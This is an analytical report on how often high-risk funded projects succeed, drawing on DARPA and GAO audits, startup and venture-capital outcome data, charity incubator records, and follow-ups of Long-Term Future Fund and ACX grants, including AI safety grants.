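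The other was an industry benchmark from Stevens and Burley's 1997 article *3,000 Raw Ideas = 1 Commercial Success!* It gives a new product's chance of commercial success at each stage of development, as Richardson reproduces it:

| Starting point | Chance of commercial success |
|---|---|
| Raw idea | 0.03% |
| Idea | 0.3% |
| Small project | 0.83% |
| Significant development | 11% |
| Major development | 25% |
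| Launch | 59% |

Richardson judged that DARPA's programs mostly fall between a significant and a major development, and so expected 18% to 25% of them to succeed. On that basis, both DARPA programs did better than industry.

The comparison depends on which row DARPA programs belong in. Someone who saw a DARPA program as a small project would have expected a success rate below 1% and found 67% almost unbelievable. The definitions of success also differ. A commercial product has to make money, while a DARPA product can count as a success if one military program adopts it. Richardson calls the comparison incomplete and concludes only that DARPA is doing "at least a credible job".

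### Why government auditors could not calculate a rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later tried to measure DARPA's record on a larger scale. Its 2015 report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, covers 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO found that it could not report a reliable transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transition too inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have overstated the chances of a program that was just starting, because it would have covered only programs that finished successfully.

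The measured success rate depends on how "transition" is defined. For example, DARPA had funded work on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted the project as a transition because it had gone on to further development, but GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended. The Defense Department had no standard definition to settle the matter, and Richardson's rule, which counts adoption by a major development program, would not clearly settle it either. In a group of 18 programs, reclassifying one changes the rate by almost six percentage points.

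GAO also examined a random sample of ten programs in detail and identified four factors that contributed to transition:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest
- collaboration with the organizations that might adopt or develop the technology
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important factors, and both were generally visible when a program began. The other two appeared only once the work was under way. A funder deciding on a grant can therefore use the first two to adjust its forecast, but can only guess at the others. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor should change the forecast.

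GAO recommended that DARPA regularly review its programs' transition plans, train its managers better and share more technical data. The Defense Department declined to make these changes, and GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA treats transition as secondary to creating radically new technology, which may be a sensible priority for the agency. But as a result, the best-known funder of high-risk research has no reliable record of how often its programs succeed.

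### Do most DARPA projects fail?

There appears to be no published count behind the claim, often made by people who admire DARPA, that most of its projects fail. GAO could not calculate a rate from DARPA's own records, and the 1991 programs suggest that most projects succeed, if success means transition.

The closest thing to a source is the earlier figures that led Richardson's team to expect about 25% of programs to transition, which would mean three in four fail. If those figures came from records as incomplete as the team's own list, they were far too low.

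The claim also fits how DARPA describes itself. Eberhardt Rechtin, a former director, said of one program, "When we fail, we fail big." The Congressional Research Service describes several memorable failures, including research in the 1970s on using telepathy for spying and a "mechanical elephant" for carrying loads through the jungles of Vietnam. In 2011 an experimental hypersonic aircraft exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight. These cases show that DARPA takes risks, but calculating a success rate from a list of failures or successes also requires the total number of programs.

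The claim that most DARPA projects fail is much more plausible if success means a large payoff. None of the 18 programs from 1991 had produced a disruptive product by 2001, and only four had produced a very significant one. Most programs can fail by this standard even if two-thirds of them succeed by another.

### Programs that start with nearly finished technology

The Defense Department also runs programs that take over when a technology is close to ready. GAO's *Defense Technology Development*, an audit from 2013, covers 20 of them, which together spent about $7.9 billion over three years. The programs reported that, on average, more than 70% of their projects had transitioned. Rates for individual programs ranged from about 55% to 85%.

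These programs start with technology that is much closer to use than DARPA's. GAO found that most target fairly mature technology, partly because many allow only a year or two, and immature technology is unlikely to be ready in that time. One program tests equipment that other countries have already developed. A high success rate is unsurprising when most of the technical risk has been resolved before a project starts, just as a drug entering Phase III has a far better chance of approval than one entering Phase I.

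The 70% also includes some doubtful successes. About a quarter of the projects went to other organizations, such as test centers, for further development, much like the biofouling project. If this means a quarter of the projects counted as transitions, excluding them lowers the rate from 70% to about 53%. The programs calculated their own rates, and most did not check what happened to a technology after handing it over. The Defense Department refused to require such checks because following hundreds of projects would take too much work.

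GAO looked at individual projects in its audit of a newer program, which gives companies up to $3 million and two years to get a technology ready for military use. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) gives the outcomes of all 52 projects that were due to finish by July 2014:

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Transitioned to a military program, another user, a major contractor or the market | 22 |
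| Technology worked, but no user had committed to it | 12 |
| Needed more development or testing | 4 |
| Missed its requirements or was no better than existing technology | 6 |
| Not finished | 8 |

Half of the 44 completed projects had transitioned. With the eight late projects included, the rate was 42% at the time and would reach 58% if all eight eventually transitioned. Late projects may well be the troubled ones, so leaving them out probably overstates the program's success rate.

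Projects most often failed because they had no committed user. The program's officials expected 85% of the projects funded in its first year to meet at least 80% of their technical goals, but only half of the completed projects found a user. The Navy had a working filter for radio interference and an interested user, but failed to get funding for it in two successive budgets. The Army tested a prototype field kitchen that nobody had planned to adopt directly, and used what it learned to write the requirements for a later program. GAO counts both as projects that did not transition, although the kitchen served its purpose.

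Ten of the Navy's 17 completed projects transitioned, as did five of the Air Force's eight, but only three of the Army's ten. The Navy and Air Force had mostly asked the offices that buy equipment what they needed, while the Army had relied on its scientists. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with GAO's finding at DARPA that initial demand for a technology helps it transition.

Even the 50% rate applies only to carefully selected projects, so it overstates the chance that the idea of an applicant who has not yet been chosen will reach users. Contractors sent in more than 11,000 short proposals between fiscal 2011 and 2015, and the program expected to fund about 435, or 4%.

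### Energy startups and small-business awards

Unlike the European Research Council's reviews, research on ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has compared grant winners with companies the agency did not fund. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* describes a 2020 study by Anna Goldstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues, who compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E funding in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age. They checked which companies survived until 2019, which were sold or went public, and how much venture capital each raised by 2017.

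Goldstein told Federal News Network that companies that won ARPA-E funding later patented at twice the rate of similar companies. C-EENRG (2020), a research center at the University of Cambridge, reports that the winners had better business results than applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged but not funded, though no better results than companies that had never applied.

The grants may have helped the winners, or ARPA-E may have picked the stronger applicants. Companies that never applied may have been closer to the market and needed a grant less. The study cannot separate these explanations, and 25 companies are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

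The data are poorer for the Small Business Innovation Research program, which has funded research at US companies with up to 500 employees since 1982. A company can receive up to $1.15 million to test an idea and build a prototype, and must then find other funding to bring it to users. The Defense Department's share of the program was about $2.7 billion for fiscal years 2010 to 2012. In 2013, GAO recommended that the department adopt a common definition of transition for these awards and collect more complete and reliable data.

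Most of the 22 successful projects in GAO's Rapid Innovation audit had earlier received small-business awards. So some award winners do reach military users, but this is another list of successes that leaves out the companies that built a prototype and went no further, and it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA and began work in 2023, is too new for a useful count. One of its programs, Safeguarded AI, funds research on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. If transition takes five to twenty years, as Richardson found for DARPA, even ARIA's earliest projects could not be judged fairly before about 2028.

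## How often do startups and new nonprofits succeed?

About half of new US businesses are still open after five years. Of the startups funded by venture capital that have closed, gone public or been sold, only 31% were worth anything at the end, which is a stricter test than staying open. Ambitious Impact, which trains and funds people to start charities, gives the most hopeful figure for nonprofits. It estimated in 2023 that 40% of its charities matched the best in their fields.

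Researchers don't agree on what startup success means. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025) reviews 57 studies of startup success. Nineteen defined it as selling the company or listing it on a stock market, and 13 as raising more money. Six used survival or long-term viability, and only four used the company's value or the investors' return. A company can survive for years without repaying its investors, or repay them without earning them many times their stake, so each outcome needs its own base rate.

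### How many new businesses survive

For ten years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics followed private US business establishments that opened in March 2013. The table gives the share still operating.

| Age | All industries | Information | Professional, scientific and technical services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79.6% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| 2 years | 68.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| 3 years | 61.4% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
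| 5 years | 50.6% | 44.3% | 46.3% |
| 10 years | 34.7% | 29.1% | 30.9% |

The information industry includes software publishers, and professional services include private research laboratories. These two columns are therefore a little closer to AI research than the average, though most of the businesses in them do no AI research.

The five-year figure has hardly changed since. Axios (2025) reports that 51.6% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024, despite the pandemic. State rates ranged from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia.

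Closures are most common early on. About 20% of the 2013 businesses closed in their first year, but only about 8% of those that survived nine years closed in the tenth. A business that had lasted five years had a 69% chance of reaching ten, twice the chance of a new one. A funder who uses survival rates therefore needs the rate for organizations of the applicant's age.

Even the first-year survival rate is too high for someone who has just opened a business. The data include only businesses that survive to their first March, according to the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025), so a shop that opens in May and closes by Christmas never appears in them. The rate can also be too low, because the data track establishments rather than companies. An establishment is usually a single location, as Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon's Private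 Business Establishments*, so a thriving chain that shuts one branch adds a closure to the statistics.

### What venture-backed startups pay out

Founders who raise venture capital usually accept a low salary in return for a share of the company's value when it goes public or is sold. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) calculated what this arrangement had been worth to founders over about 20 years. Of the companies in their data that had gone public, been sold or shut down, half were worth more than zero at that point.

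Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, repeated the exercise with data on 157,669 US startups founded between 1987 and 2025. Of these, 82,569 had reached an end, more than five times as many as in Hall and Woodward's data, and 31% of those ended with any value, a smaller share than Hall and Woodward found. They also found much lower returns for founders, which they attribute mainly to better coverage and less reporting bias in the newer data. Companies announce successful sales but often don't announce failures. Richardson's list of DARPA products had the opposite problem, because it was missing half of the successes.

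The same data give very different success rates under different definitions:

| Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The company was worth something at the end | 31% of companies |
| The founders, as a group, received something | 19% of companies |
| An individual founder received something | 12% of founders |
| The company went public | 3% of companies |
| The company was worth over $1 billion at the end | About 1% of companies |

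The rate falls from 31% to 19% because investors' contracts usually entitle them to be paid first, which can leave the founders with nothing after a poor sale. It then falls to 12% because some founders leave. When companies filed to go public, 39% of their founders were no longer listed among the owners. Azevedo and colleagues assume that these founders received nothing, but note that some had probably sold their shares at a profit. For example, most of Facebook's five founders left before it went public, and all of them became rich.

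The company rates leave out 75,100 startups that were still operating, almost half of the total. Some of the recorded failures are also guesses, since Azevedo and colleagues count a company as shut down if it has had no funding activity for at least five years. A profitable company that needed no more money could therefore be counted as a failure. They still think 31% is probably too high, because the databases miss some failures.

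A company can be worth something at the end and still lose its investors' money. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the European Investment Fund, an EU body that finances venture capital, followed its own portfolio companies. Of 2,065 completed investments, 709 (34%) were total losses, 829 (40%) ended in a sale at a loss and 527 (26%) made a profit. Two-thirds of the companies were worth something at the end, twice the rate in the American data. This may be partly because the fund knows about every sale in its own portfolio, including tiny ones that a public database could miss.

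A few very large payoffs make up much of the total. Among startups that ended with a known positive value, the median was $40 million and the average was $283 million. The top 1% accounted for 43% of all the value. Payoffs to founders are even more unequal. Founders received an average of $5.6 million after tax, but the typical founder received nothing.

### From one funding round to the next

Startups raise money in stages, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The share that reaches the next round is the most current measure of how startups are doing, because it doesn't require waiting ten years for the companies to be sold.

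*Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) tracks 12,249 seed rounds raised between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, using data from Carta, whose software records who owns a startup's shares. Of the startups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had reached Series A two years later. No quarter's group has reached 30% since the third quarter of 2021.

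The two-year limit lowers the share of startups counted as reaching Series A. In *The Median VC Fund Should Not Be Expected to Beat the S&P*, Carta estimates that about 40% to 45% of a seed group eventually reaches Series A, and guesses that more than half of seed-stage companies will end up worthless. The two-year and eventual rates are both accurate, so an applicant could quote the higher one and a sceptic the lower.

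The rate also depends on how much money investors have to spend. Walker thinks raising the next round may have been too easy in 2020 and 2021. If so, the later fall is weak evidence that startups got worse. By December 2025 the trend had reversed again, with the 2024 group reaching Series A faster than the 2023 group, according to *Recent Seed Cohorts Are Graduating to Series A Faster* (2025).

Nonprofits face the same problem when they cite later grants as proof of success. Funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that an organization of the same quality would have found it easier to raise money in 2025 than in 2017. A later grant is evidence that another funder was persuaded, and that evidence is stronger when money is scarce.

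### How much the investors' filter matters

All of these startups had already persuaded at least one investor to fund them. The average venture capital firm considers about 200 companies and invests in four, or 2%, according to research that Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite. Grantees have passed a similar filter. How much lower an applicant's chances are than a grantee's depends on how well funders identify the projects that will succeed.

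*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses one early-stage investor's records on more than 8,000 startups it had considered. The companies it backed did better than those it scored and turned down, which did better than those it didn't score. So the investor could tell good prospects from bad ones to some extent. Even so, only 32% of the companies it backed went on to raise more than $10 million in venture capital, and 13% raised more than $25 million.

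The investor had scored each startup's team, market, product and prospects for an eventual sale. The team score was the best predictor of whether a startup would raise at least $1 million from anyone, but it did not explain larger rounds or long-term success. The market and product scores explained those better. Jang and Kaplan conclude that investors probably give the team too much weight. One investor's scores are not enough to determine how grantmakers should judge proposals, but a funder that scores applicants on several qualities can check years later which scores predicted outcomes.

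Other research finds almost no sign of investor skill. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with 1,000 random versions of each, which replaced every investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to do extremely well, and about two percentage points less likely to fail completely.

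This study uses a crude measure of success. Knicker and colleagues did not know what the companies were worth, so they divided the size of each company's next funding round by the size of its current one. A company that raised nothing more within three years scored zero, whether it had gone bankrupt or become profitable. About 18% of portfolios scored zero because none of their companies raised another round within those three years.

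The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The random portfolios contained only startups that some investor had already backed, so Knicker and colleagues tested whether investors can choose well among funded companies. Jang and Kaplan looked at all the candidates, about 70% of which never raised even $1 million. It may be fairly easy to reject weak candidates but nearly impossible to predict which of the rest will be huge.

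The extreme success of a few investors does not show that they have rare talent. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, studied more than 100,000 people who worked at US venture capital firms. Fewer than 40% of those who had made any investment were ever credited with a successful one, and 5% of them earned 90% of the profits. But when a few companies produce most of the value, whoever happens to own them will look talented. Knicker and colleagues found that the best real portfolios did no better than the best random ones.

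Funding can also postpone failure. *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) compares venture-backed companies with others using 25 years of US data. The venture-backed companies failed less often overall, mostly because fewer of them failed in the first years after the investment. In an earlier version of the paper, venture-backed companies that survived their first five years were more likely to fail after that than other companies that had survived as long. Puri and Zarutskie interpret this pattern as a sign that the investors were patient. For a funder, survival during a grant is therefore weak evidence of success, because the grant is covering the costs.

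### One charity incubator's record

Ambitious Impact, or AIM, was called Charity Entrepreneurship until 2024. It researches ideas for charities, recruits founders, matches them in pairs, trains them for two months and helps them to get a first grant of $50,000 to $200,000. By early 2023 it had helped to start 23 charities in four years. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) sorts them into three groups:

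- 40% matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, such as those that independent evaluators recommend
- 40% were in a "steady state", either doing some good at a lower level or too new or unclear to judge
- 20% had closed or might close in the future

If the percentages describe those 23 charities, about nine belonged to the top group. One reader of the announcement called the rates implausibly good, pointing out that the charities were small and young, that many charities achieve little, and that the same post invited people to apply to the program. Another suspected circular reasoning. If an incubator picks an idea because its research rates the idea highly, and then uses the same research to judge the charity, the charity is almost guaranteed a good rating as long as the founders do what they planned.

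The incubator's co-founder agreed that this was a real concern and said the solution was evaluation by outsiders with no reason to favor its charities. The co-founder also gave two reasons to expect a higher success rate than for startups. Few charities compete to do the most good per dollar, so easy opportunities remain. Charities can also succeed at a smaller size. One with a budget of $1 million a year could count as a success if it did twice as much good per dollar as the best existing charities, while a startup investor would hardly notice a company that small. If success meant a real chance of becoming very large, the co-founder thought the rate might be about one in 25.

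AIM's chief executive later estimated that about a third of its charities were leaders in their fields. The estimate was roughly one in ten for charities that other founders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had started alone or through other incubators. The chief executive attributed part of the gap to AIM's careful choice of ideas and founders, and part to its reputation, since some funders prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. To the extent that success is judged by money raised, AIM's reputation therefore improves its record regardless of what its charities achieve.

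### What outside evaluators found

By the end of 2024, AIM had launched more than 40 charities. AIM (2024) lists six that had received reviews or large grants from outside organizations:

| Charity | Work | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Family Empowerment Media | Radio messages about contraception in Nigeria | Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that it was 22 times as cost-effective as giving people cash |
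| Lead Exposure Elimination Project | Campaigns against lead paint | Founders Pledge recommended it to donors |
| Suvita | Vaccination reminders in India | GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated 23 times cash and recommended a $3.3 million grant |
| Fortify Health | Adding iron and vitamins to flour in India | GiveWell estimated 8 times cash and recommended $8.2 million |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Better conditions for farmed shrimp | Animal Charity Evaluators called it exceptional |
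| Fish Welfare Initiative | Better conditions for farmed fish | Animal Charity Evaluators recommended it |

Six out of more than 40 is less than 15%, but over half of the charities were under two years old, and evaluators had hardly had time to look at them. All six were among the 23 that AIM had launched by early 2023, or 26% of that older group. This is still below the incubator's 40%, but it may be too low, because AIM describes the list as a sample and says that about a quarter of the outside reviews it knows of are not public.

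The assessments vary in strength. GiveWell recommended $500,000 for Family Empowerment Media to run a randomized trial. It thought the work could be highly cost-effective and the trial would be informative, but it had not evaluated the charity in depth, so the grant is not a finding that the work is effective. Outside evaluators may also rely on the same published studies as the incubator, as one of the sceptical readers pointed out, and would then repeat any errors in them.

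A reasonable range for the success rate of the older AIM charities is therefore 25% to 40%, if success means that informed people consider the charity one of the best in its field. But AIM starts from an idea that its researchers have already compared with many others, often a health program with published trials behind it. A founder with an untested method for making AI systems safe has no such evidence, so the chief executive's rough figure of one in ten for other founders may be a closer comparison.

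### Why new charities close

Bennett (2016), in *Factors contributing to the early failure of small new charity start-ups*, surveyed the former heads of 182 British charities that had closed within two years of registering, and the heads of 356 that had survived that long. The survey can show how the two groups differ. Closed charities made up about a third of the sample, but this isn't an estimate of the failure rate, because the proportion depends on how many people in each group Bennett contacted and how many replied.

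Both groups remembered serious trouble with funding, planning, marketing and management skills, and their own workload. If these problems were equally common in both groups, they have a likelihood ratio of 1. The groups differed in what they said about competition from other charities, conflict inside the organization, networking and background research. Charities were also significantly more likely to survive if the people running them had worked in a charity before, which a funder can check before making a grant.

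The evidence has weaknesses. People described their own failures and successes from memory, and someone whose charity has collapsed may remember more quarrels than someone whose charity is doing well. Fewer than half of Bennett's target group took part.

Some charities close for better reasons. The Maternal Health Initiative was founded through AIM's 2022 program and tested two ways of adding contraceptive counselling to routine care after childbirth in Ghana, in pilots that ended in December 2023. After studying the results and the wider evidence, the founders concluded that the work was not among the most cost-effective available, so they shut the charity down and gave its remaining money to other organizations.

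In the four-level scheme, the team delivered the pilots, did not get the result it hoped for, and stopped before spending more. It would fall among the 20% that had closed or might close in AIM's 2023 categories, but it probably did more good by closing than it would have by continuing a program its founders no longer believed in.

### Why survival is a poor measure for nonprofits

A business that survives for years has usually found customers willing to pay for what it sells. A charity's money mostly comes from donors, who rarely use its services and may never learn whether they work. A charity's survival therefore shows that it can raise money, but is much weaker evidence that it helps the people it was set up to serve.

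Charities also have incentives to continue programs that don't work. Staff would lose their jobs if a charity closed, founders would have to admit failure in public, and donors seldom ask for their money back. 80,000 Hours' *Sarah Eustis-Guthrie on why she shut down her charity*, an interview with a co-founder of the Maternal Health Initiative, discusses such incentives. A high survival rate in a group of nonprofits could therefore mean either that they are doing well or that nobody is checking whether their programs work.

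Charities sometimes close without being in money trouble. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *why one charity chose to wind down while still flush with cash* describes Full Frame, an American charity that grew out of a group supporting homeless women and chose to close while it could still pay its bills. The article also reports that a group of funders has started setting aside money to help charities close in an orderly way.

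AI safety organizations have often changed form, so counting only how many of the original organizations survive would overlook work that continued in a new one. METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. The same year, the nonprofit Ought spun off its main product, the research assistant Elicit, into a company.

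Other organizations have kept their name but changed their purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent many years on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. In early 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. The organization survived, but a donor who had paid for the research would have to record that its leaders had lost confidence in that approach.

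The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which helped establish AI safety as an academic subject, closed in April 2024 after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed administrative conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising funds. A survival table would count the institute as a failure, the same as an organization that never produced anything.

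These four cases are well known because something notable happened to them, so they can't be used to estimate how often new AI safety organizations fail. That would take a list of every organization that started in a given year, including those that closed before becoming well known, and a record of what each one set out to do.

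## What became of past AI safety and related grants?

The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to individuals and new organizations, increasingly for work on AI safety. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 of the early grants and judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected. There was too little information to judge six others, and the success rate depends heavily on how those six are counted.

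### Twenty-three early grants

Sempere chose the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. Sempere deliberately kept the search for each grantee short, using Google and two websites where people in the field often post their work, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
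| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

If success means doing at least as well as expected, these figures give three different success rates:

| Treatment of the six unclear grants | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) |
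| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Count them as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but later learned that some of the silent grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the 48% is probably too low. The 65% would be right if the unclear grants had succeeded as often as the rest, but they probably succeeded less often, because successes usually leave more evidence than failures. The true figure for these grants most likely lies between the two. The sample is also small. With 11 successes in 17 clear cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 86%.

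The grants with unclear outcomes were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. If they are counted as failures, only 41% of the money went to successful projects.

Another five grants, worth $195,000, are missing from the table because Sempere had a conflict of interest. If these are counted as unknowns, the possible success rate ranges from 39% (11 of 28) to 79% (22 of 28).

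The review's text gives "a 30 to 40% success rate", but its table shows 11 successes among 23 grants, or about 48%. Counting all 28 grants or counting by money gives a figure close to 40%, though Sempere doesn't explain the calculation. The table is the safer source for a grant model.

### What "as expected" measures

These categories measure surprise more than absolute success. A project that everyone expected to achieve little, and did, would count as having gone as expected. When a reader asked whose expectations the review had used, the reviewer said they had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This is closer to a test of success, but the standard still differs between grants.

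Sempere published two of the individual assessments, and neither shows a large payoff. One grant, of $39,000, went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so the grant did better than expected. It was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. The other grant, of $50,000, went to a community center in Moscow and did as well as expected. According to the center's organizer, the money kept it open until it could support itself.

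Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which suggests that the expectations were about right on average, though not how high they were. Nobody had written down a probability for each grant in advance, so the reviewer had to infer the expectations from short public write-ups.

Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. In a survey of British charities, Bennett similarly found that new charities were more likely to survive if their leaders had worked in a charity before. But Sempere gives no counts, so a funder can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Sempere's method may also explain part of the difference, because a quick online search is more likely to find the work of someone who already has a following.

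### Later accounts of the fund's grants

Sempere's 23 grants are less than 3% of all the fund's grants. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) names seven public grantees that stood out, including Miles and SERI MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Bergal, who chaired the fund, judged its overall effect to be positive. Like Richardson's list of DARPA products, Bergal's list includes only successes, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023 alone.

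That growth is also why the fund published less about its grants. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while most of the people judging them worked on the fund only 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports and let some grants go unlisted. Bergal thinks this probably helped the fund make more good grants, but outsiders can no longer check a complete list.

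In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) searched the fund's public database for outcomes and singled out a $100,000 video game grant that had not produced a finished game. A single grant chosen because it looks bad can't be used to estimate a success rate. One commenter pointed out that the grant was made when money was unusually plentiful. A member of the fund's team added that its few grants for speculative advocacy had rarely succeeded. The fund had also paid for some evaluations of past grants but was unhappy with the results.

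When the LTFF's managers stepped down in 2026, they closed the fund instead of handing over its name. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. If so, even a complete record of its grants might be a poor guide to what other grantmakers would achieve. The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, expects most of its grants to have little or no return and has promised quarterly reports with impact assessments.

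### ACX Grants after one and three years

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants, which funds projects in many fields, from drug development to animal welfare. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025) follows up 73 projects, 40 from the first round (announced in late 2021) and 33 from the second (early 2024). The two rounds cost about $3 million. Grantees reported most of the outcomes themselves, and Alexander added comments.

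After one year, the first group rated their own progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings made public, 24 (73%) were above 5 and five were below it. Sempere rated 35% of the grants with enough information as better than expected, but those were different grants, so the comparison isn't a direct test of bias. The ACX grantees may have been too modest when they applied, too generous to themselves a year later, or lucky. Several had received much larger grants in the meantime from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022.

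The early ratings matched later outcomes in some cases but not others. A team developing software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10, then switched to AI safety after the release of GPT-4. Another project with a 10, a treatment for parasitic worms, had reached Phase II trials by 2025. The researcher who gave the lowest rating, a 1, eventually returned the money.

By 2025, 13 of the first 40 grantees and 4 of the next 33 had not sent the latest update, which is 17 of 73 overall (23%). Some had a good excuse, because many of the requests went to spam folders. The projects that sent no update had also fared very differently. One was the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better government science funding. Alexander could follow its work in public and counted it among the most impressive grantees. Another, a journal for unconventional research, had closed. Alexander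 could find no information about two others.

Alexander did not sort the 73 projects into successes and failures, and some would be hard to classify. One group campaigned for Seattle to adopt approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, and voters narrowly chose it. The project failed at its stated aim, but Seattle still changed its voting system, possibly for the better. Another group published the survey it had promised on trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Alexander liked the paper but could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind.

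The clearest measure of success is for startups. About a fifth of the grants, or roughly 15, went to projects that aimed to become valuable companies. Alexander found evidence that three of them (about 20%) had reached a value of at least $1 million, though some of the valuations were old and one of the three companies was struggling to find revenue.

### Which applicants did well

Alexander was most impressed by the groups that lobby governments, and thought the animal welfare groups had also done very well. The science grants were harder to judge, because many had led to published papers but it was unclear whether the papers had changed anything. Alexander acknowledges that lobbyists may also be better than scientists at making their work sound successful. Politicians may encourage lobbyists without changing policy.

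People with strong credentials usually did better than small, informal startups. Alexander found this disappointing. There was at least one big exception, Manifold, a prediction market that began with a $20,000 grant. Many of the best grantees also worked very fast.

Good writing in an application also seemed to predict success, which would give it a likelihood ratio above 1. But people who write good applications probably also write good progress reports, and Alexander relied on those reports to judge success. Alexander, a blogger, also calls this conclusion self-serving.

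In almost every case where Alexander had liked an idea but could not see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting intermediate achievement, the doubt proved correct. This suggests that a grant model should estimate the chance of uptake separately from the chance of a good result, even when a good result is likely. The evidence is one person's impressions of a varied group of projects, not a count of outcomes.

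### The AI safety grants, level by level

Seven of the 73 grants were for AI safety or closely related work. The last column below gives each grant's rating on the four-level scheme, based on what Alexander reports.

| Purpose of the grant | What had happened by 2025 | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Help a researcher interview for professorships | The researcher got a post and leads AI safety research | Result |
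| Start a lobbying group in Australia | The group survived and became Good Ancestors | Result |
| Help one person start in AI safety research | The grantee runs a university AI safety group in Argentina | Result |
| Support a fellowship for AI journalists | Seven fellows finished, but Alexander could not find the specific program in the grant | Delivery, with some doubt |
| Fund more AI lobbying by Good Ancestors | Alexander credits the group with getting Australia to sign an international AI safety declaration | Uptake |
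| Hold a workshop on AI safety | The workshop took place | Delivery |
| Help Apart Research train AI safety researchers | The organization was operating but urgently needed money | Delivery |

All seven grants delivered something, if the fellowship counts. Four (57%) got the result they hoped for, one (14%) reached uptake, and none had produced a large payoff. With so few grants, one success in seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%. The first Australian grant could also count as uptake, since it created the group that later influenced the government, and this would double the uptake rate.

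None of the seven grants paid for a specific technical result. When a grant was meant to help someone enter the field, "result" means only that the person got a job or kept working on AI safety. The 57% is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a new method for controlling AI systems is to work.

Two more grantees, the drug-trial team and a political candidate who joined an AI policy think tank after losing an election, moved into AI safety from other fields. They do not belong in the tally because they would be counted just because they ended up in AI safety, so including them could only raise the success rate.

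A third round of ACX Grants has since funded 42 of 654 applications (6%), according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The round includes $15,000 to train AI models to report accurately on how they make decisions, which is closer to technical research. The announcement covers the awards but not their outcomes.

### Forecasts for 18 current proposals

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) gives probabilities of uptake by the end of 2028 for 18 AI safety proposals that were open on July 31, 2026. An AI system built by FutureSearch produced these forecasts, which don't measure how often past grants succeeded.

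The system estimated each probability twice, once assuming the donor gives nothing and once assuming the donor gives the full amount still needed. Other funders may contribute in either case.

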